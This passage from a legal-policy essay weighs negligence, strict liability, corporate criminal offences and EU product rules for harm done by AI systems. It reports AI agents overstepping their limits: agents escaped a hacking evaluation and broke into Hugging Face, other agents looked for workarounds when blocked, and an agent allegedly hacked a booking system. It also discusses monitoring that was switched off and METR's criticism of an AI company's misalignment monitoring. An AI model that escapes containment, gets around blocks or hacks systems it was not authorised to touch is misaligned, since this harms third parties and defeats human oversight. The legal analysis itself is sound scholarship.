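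Uthmeier's request has a similar problem. He made it in his June suit, which the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says concerns concealed risks and aggressive marketing of ChatGPT. A court normally fits an injunction to the wrong it is meant to prevent, so it could stop misleading advertisements or require warnings without stopping research on new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so no court had imposed a complete halt by then.

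### A damaged company's negligence claim

A company in Hugging Face's position would have less trouble establishing a duty of care than the families in Tumbler Ridge would. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it could not argue that it had no duty to control a stranger. The rule on financial loss may still mean that OpenAI owed no duty for some losses.

How foreseeable the damage was depends mostly on when it happened. Even if the University of New Mexico had suffered a loss from the attempt on 25 May, it would have a difficult case, because OpenAI may not yet have seen any agents misbehave. By July OpenAI had the sightings in May, the alert in June and the outage. Although it could argue that none of these involved an attack on another company, OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so its staff could reasonably have expected an agent that reached the internet to use those skills. Anyone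 harmed in September would have the best case, because by then OpenAI had investigated a serious attack and published its findings.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, while those that entered the Australian site were collecting data with permission to use the web. OpenAI could therefore argue that a containment failure did not warn it about agents it had deliberately given web access. But when something blocked them, both groups looked for another way to finish the task. A claimant should define the danger as that behaviour, much as the plaintiffs in the Tesla case focused on inattentive drivers instead of the objects their cars hit.

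Other developers' incidents also count towards notice. After July, any AI company that ran similar tests had reason to check its own containment, even if its models had never caused trouble.

OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, which would have caused a delay. It could also have kept monitoring in place. OpenAI explains that it disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full ability. That is a good reason to remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack, but a poor reason to remove monitoring, since somebody can watch a test without limiting what the model does. According to the technical report, the guardrails OpenAI uses for its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had already built these guardrails, though they may have needed some adapting.

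The report would be valuable evidence. Under the rule on later repairs, a jury might hear about the missed signals but not the new safeguards OpenAI adopted in response.

Proving causation should be easier than in the chatbot cases, because no suicidal user or gunman made the final decision. A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, also prevents developers from escaping liability by blaming the AI system. Developers can still argue that their conduct did not cause the loss or that somebody else shares the blame. Meta could blame Irregular, and any defendant could blame poor security at the company its agents attacked. Smaller victims may never discover whose agent damaged their site.

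A negligence claim may succeed even if outsiders don't fully understand the AI system. Anat Lior, a law professor who supports a narrow duty to warn, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining its data. A claimant could make a similar argument about an agent that leaves a closed test. The inference is weaker, though, because a car clearly should stop at a red light, whereas experts may disagree about whether a careful lab could have contained a very capable model.

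Punitive damages would be much harder to win. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue were probably too junior, so the claimant would need to show that somebody senior knew about the warnings in May and June.

Negligence has an advantage over the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because it does not require intent. The Act lets some hacking victims sue, but no court has decided whose intent counts when an AI system breaks in without instructions.

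### Losses that negligence law may not cover

Even a company that proves all this may recover little, because negligence law generally does not compensate financial loss unless it results from an injury to the claimant or damage to its property.

The 2019 ruling followed a gas leak near Los Angeles that drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court refused to let those businesses recover their lost income in negligence. It worried that there would be no sensible place to stop, since a shop's suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, could also claim to have lost money. An exception covers some claimants whom the defendant's work was meant to affect. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder for business it lost because his work on its premises was slow. This exception is unlikely to help Hugging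 Face, because OpenAI was not running its tests for Hugging Face's benefit.

A hacked company would therefore try to show damage to its property. If agents corrupt files or leave servers unusable, the repair costs could plausibly count. Copied code is a harder case because the owner still has the original. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass because the computers still worked properly, and the time staff lost to the messages was not damage to the machines. *Hamidi* was not a negligence case, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning against a claim for the time Hugging Face's staff spent investigating.

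Some states more readily allow negligence suits over financial losses. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that employees could sue a hospital group for such losses after thieves stole their personal data, because the employer had a duty to protect the data it had collected. OpenAI's own agents took Hugging Face's code, which is arguably a stronger reason to impose a duty than the hospital group's collection of data.

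If an escaped agent wiped the servers of the pharmacy company from the earlier example, the company could probably claim the cost of restoring them, and perhaps the profits it lost while they were down. A pharmacy that lost a day's sales because the assistant was unavailable probably could not claim for those sales. An AI incident could disrupt thousands of businesses this way, so the rule may leave the victims to bear most of the losses.

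### Frameworks, state laws and METR's review

A jury in such a case would have few established rules for how to test a dangerous AI model. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers testing models rely mainly on monitoring by other AI systems or on instructions in the prompt. A developer that did the same could cite industry custom, but custom would not be a complete defence.

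Claimants could use developers' own safety frameworks, the published documents in which a company says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards it will use. A company that promised a safeguard and did not use it will struggle to argue that the safeguard was impractical. However, courts do not usually treat internal policies as the legal standard, partly because that would penalise companies for aiming higher than the law requires. Automatically treating a broken promise as negligence would also lead lawyers to advise developers to promise less.

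California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, reduces that problem. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, which must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. Only the attorney general can seek the Act's penalties, but in a private suit, California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. However, the Act is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A judge could decide that it was not meant to prevent the theft of four code repositories. Complying with the Act also would not prove that a developer had been careful, since a company can write a weak framework and follow it.

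In October 2026 METR, an outside reviewer, assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models (the tendency to pursue goals their developer did not intend) posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing evidence Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

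This review is better evidence of notice than of reasonable care, which it does not define, and it concerns disasters much larger than the incidents of 2026. If one of Anthropic's agents damages another company in 2027 and better monitoring would have prevented it, the claimant can show that independent experts had criticised that monitoring months before. Anthropic would then need to show what it changed, or why it reasonably disagreed. A developer could avoid this kind of evidence by refusing outside reviews, but a jury might question the refusal.

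### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he had no plans to sue over the breach, but he told CBS he feared the spread of attacks by AI agents whose creators are not accountable for them.

Hugging Face likely has both legal and practical reasons not to sue OpenAI. Much of its loss may be staff time and copied code, which are difficult to claim in negligence. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI demand internal records about Hugging Face's security and argue that weaknesses in it contributed to the breach. Both companies depend on good relations with other AI developers, and OpenAI has already published much of what Hugging Face might have wanted to learn from a suit.

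Delangue could still change his mind and sue, since California generally allows three years for property damage suits. By then the state's case may have produced internal records showing who at OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June.

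## Whether negligence is the right rule for AI companies

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather leave AI safety to lawsuits than write new rules. How well that works depends on what victims have to prove. Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful, so most victims will have to prove negligence. Some critics of the negligence rule want developers to pay without proof of carelessness. Others want the law to treat an AI system's acts as the company's own, or want a new criminal offence.

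### The same injuries under two rules

Suppose the pharmacy company acts on its forty reports. It fixes the decimal-point error, tests the assistant thoroughly and adds a separate check on children's doses. The company has now taken every reasonable precaution, but the assistant still seriously injures five people a year in ways nobody could have predicted. A rival with the same product ignores its own forty reports, and its assistant seriously injures 25 people a year. Each injury does $3 million of harm.

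| | Careful company | Company that ignored reports |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries per year | 5 | 25 |
| Total harm | $15m | $75m |
| Compensation under negligence | Nothing | $60m to $75m |
| Compensation under strict liability | $15m | $75m |

The careful company's victims recover nothing in negligence because it did not breach its duty. The rival pays about the same under either rule. The fix would have prevented 20 of its 25 injuries, so $60 million of the harm is its fault. If nobody can tell which 20, each victim can argue that there is an 80 percent chance the fix would have prevented their injury. A court that accepted this statistical evidence would award the full $75 million.

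Strict liability would still make it cheaper for the rival's victims to sue, because they would not need an expert to testify about which precaution was missing. Their lawyers would probably look for that testimony anyway if they wanted punitive damages. The choice between negligence and strict liability therefore matters most for companies that were careful, or that nobody can prove were careless.

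### Benefits a developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because AI can help many people who never pay the developer. Suppose the careful company's assistant also catches pharmacists' mistakes that would have injured 20 people a year, and earns the company $10 million. Under strict liability the company would owe $15 million, so it might withdraw the assistant to avoid the loss, which would lead to 15 more injuries a year. The company could raise its prices, but most of the patients it protects are not its customers and never learn that it helped them.

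The same problem affects smaller decisions. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves would make its model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

Governments could instead subsidise useful AI and make developers pay for all the harm it causes, as Weil suggested in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). This would work well if officials could measure the benefits. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular answer. Officials would have to reward useful answers individually, which seems unworkable.

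Negligence also covers more situations than product liability, which is a poor fit when a model escapes from an internal test or a thief copies it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise thinks tort law needs targeted changes, not a replacement. He compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused with the similar difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

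Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law has gaps, and proposes two changes. The first would let jurors infer that a developer was careless from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a child to commit suicide. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. The second would extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human criminal would. This could help a company like Hugging Face, whose losses negligence law may not currently cover.

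The first change would bring negligence closer to strict liability, as he acknowledges. It would also make the rule depend less on records of earlier failures, which victims often cannot get without suing.

### Tigers, dynamite and frontier models

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI is dangerous in the same way as keeping a tiger or blasting rock. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong its cage was, and a company that blasts rock must pay for injuries from the rubble. Weil returned to the subject in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), after the escapes of summer 2026.

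Weil's best argument is that negligence liability depends on a missing precaution, and there may not be one. Some models behave dangerously in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that in such cases there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". Even when a developer skipped a test, the victim has to prove that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody fully understands the model.

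Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a British judge said that if cricket creates a substantial risk at a particular ground, nobody should play it there.

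But the cricket club won that case. A ball had hit a woman in the road outside, and the judges thought the club was not careless because the chance of this was so small. She bore the loss herself, which is the result Weil objects to. Ramakrishnan's reply works for a model that no reasonable company would release, but it does not help someone injured by a model that was worth releasing despite a small risk.

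Courts would have trouble adopting Weil's rule on their own. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and remains highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. The first condition will be harder to meet as more companies develop powerful models. Courts have also generally applied this doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. An essay in Tech Policy Press suggests that courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could also act.

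The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for causing at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or for significantly disrupting critical infrastructure. It would leave other claims, including negligence, in place.

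No single incident in the AI cases now in court comes close to those numbers. However, the bill also counts total harm over any 12 months, so a widely used chatbot could reach the threshold through separate deaths. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computing power.

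### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
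| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic programme is cheapest for it. The basic programme's cost plus the developer's expected loss is $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

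Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because it can escape liability by being careful. His own figures only partly support this. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it and face no liability. But Hand's test requires the $200 million comprehensive programme, because its extra cost is much smaller than the harm it prevents. The developer would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy than to spend that much. A developer with $200 billion in assets would choose the comprehensive programme under either rule.

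Much smaller claims can also exceed a company's remaining assets. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026.

Weil would make developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been disasters. Suppose an escaped agent does $1 million of damage, and experts think one such escape in a thousand would cause a $100 billion catastrophe. The court would add $100 million in punitive damages for that risk. This would give a developer a strong reason to act on its first near miss. But Weil's proposal would not require proof of malice or recklessness, which would change the law in most states. Punitive damages of a hundred times the compensation would also be hard to reconcile with the constitutional limits that Tesla cites in its appeal.

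### When an AI system's acts count as the company's

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it trained them well. Mihailis Diamantis would apply a similar rule to AI. As Slabe explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), the law would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The best argument for this rule is that a company should not be able to reduce its liability by giving an employee's work to software.

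In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. This approach suits published statements, but it is harder to apply to crimes and negligence claims, which also depend on what someone intended or how careful they were.

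Diamantis would let courts infer a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Repeated failures could then help prove the company's guilt as well as show that it had notice. Slabe objects that investigating such a pattern could be difficult and expensive. He also objects that the rule ignores safeguards, so a company that acted on every report could be as guilty as one that ignored them all.

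Another problem is deciding whether an AI system was careless. Diamantis has explored comparing its error rate with that of competent people. Ramakrishnan points out that if nearly all doctors used the same diagnostic model, its error rate would match theirs, and the model could never count as careless. He also imagines a model that wrongly says a poisonous mushroom is safe. The model might be negligent if it invented the answer, but might not be if it copied the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied. The developer's responsibility should not depend on that difference.

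It may also be unclear whose "employee" an agent is. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The agent could be considered the employee of the man, who chose the task, or of the developer, who shaped how the agent would pursue it.

These objections show that Diamantis's rule could not replace negligence. They are weaker against using the two rules together, since an employer can already be liable for its own carelessness as well as that of its employees.

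### A crime of failing to prevent harm

In August 2026, Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, proposed a new corporate offence modelled on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under section 199, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

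Slabe would require prosecutors to prove two things about an AI company:

- Its AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute. Prosecutors would not need to show that the system knew or intended anything.
- The company developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, such as OpenAI's hacking tests.

The company would then have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

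Slabe calls this offence "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed", meaning that the company must show it was probably careful. If the evidence about its precautions is evenly balanced, a court would convict it. On the same evidence, the company would win an ordinary negligence suit or a prosecution for criminal negligence, because the other side has to prove carelessness.

If such a law had applied to the Hugging Face attack, prosecutors could have used OpenAI's account to show that its agents broke in. OpenAI would have had to justify continuing the evaluation after the alert on 27 June. Prosecutors would not have needed to prove a gross breach, as British corporate manslaughter law requires, or to find an employee who meant to help commit the crime, as Florida's current law on abetting may require.

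Reversing the burden of proof would also give companies a good reason to investigate failures and record what they did about them. In an ordinary negligence case, missing records can hurt the victim. With the burden reversed, a company without incident logs, test results or minutes of its safety decisions would struggle to prove its defence.

The main objection is that prosecutors should have to prove guilt. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to make defendants prove some defences, but said there were limits. A company could argue that the state must prove carelessness because carelessness is the whole reason for the punishment. Slabe answers that the company holds the evidence. He also cites two cases in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations they had not personally committed, although officers could raise the defence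 that they had been powerless to prevent them.

The wording would need work. If "developed and deployed" means that one company must have done both, it would not cover a business that runs another company's model, and it might not cover the model's developer. The threshold also matters, because a low one could involve prosecutors in minor accidents and a high one could exclude the near misses that Slabe wants companies to take seriously.

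Slabe expects few convictions and mainly wants companies to change how they work. He would keep the defence, because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the stigma of a conviction and could deter useful work.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Axios notes that the directive will make compensation easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

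The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. American judges still disagree about whether software is a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale if they come from software updates it controls or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. So the pharmacy company could not defend itself against a claim over such a defect by showing that its assistant was safe at launch.

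If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

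The directive limits companies' liability. Unless a country has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company with forty reports of the same defect could hardly use this defence. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm and damage to personal property or data, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover its business losses.

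Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a draft in December 2025. Individuals cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline would depend on its existing law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, so the rules for negligence claims still vary from country to country.

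### Open models, insurance and useful products

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot monitor or withdraw the copies others have downloaded. If it later learns of a dangerous failure, it can warn users and publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Wider liability could therefore discourage developers from releasing open models, which help independent safety researchers and people defending computer systems.

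Lawmakers can limit this effect. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. The Future of Life Institute instead proposes making developers strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving their released weights, including modified versions. Exempting all open models would encourage companies to avoid liability by giving up their ability to fix a model. Strict liability could also encourage open releases. Ramakrishnan notes that victims may find it harder to trace an attack to an open model, so a developer might release one partly to avoid being found. Negligence discourages this somewhat, since a jury can treat a reckless release as a breach.

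Insurance works best when insurers can estimate how often something will go wrong. They have little basis for estimating this with a general-purpose model, because its users may do almost anything with it. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to make manufacturers liable for harm from other companies' products used with their own, partly because it doubted that they could insure against unknowable risks. That concern is weaker once a failure has recurred. An insurer could use forty reports of it to help set a price, and could refuse to renew the policy until the company fixed the problem.

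Wider liability could also slow the development of useful products, and Ramakrishnan thinks it has probably driven valuable ones, such as vaccines, from the market. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The model bill partly addresses the concern about smaller developers by covering only frontier developers, but a small company that builds on their models could still pay higher prices.

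The economist Joshua Gans has modelled those higher prices for AI that helps both attackers and defenders. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), the best level of liability balances gains in security against the loss of productive users. Under some assumptions, a monopolist whose service is worth providing should be liable for part of the harm but never all. This result is theoretical, so a court cannot use it to determine how much a particular developer should pay.

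Kahn suggests that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for a hospital software company's mistakes might prefer to sell the hospital software itself, so that it could control the safeguards and keep the profit. That might make the product safer, but it would also leave hospitals with fewer suppliers.
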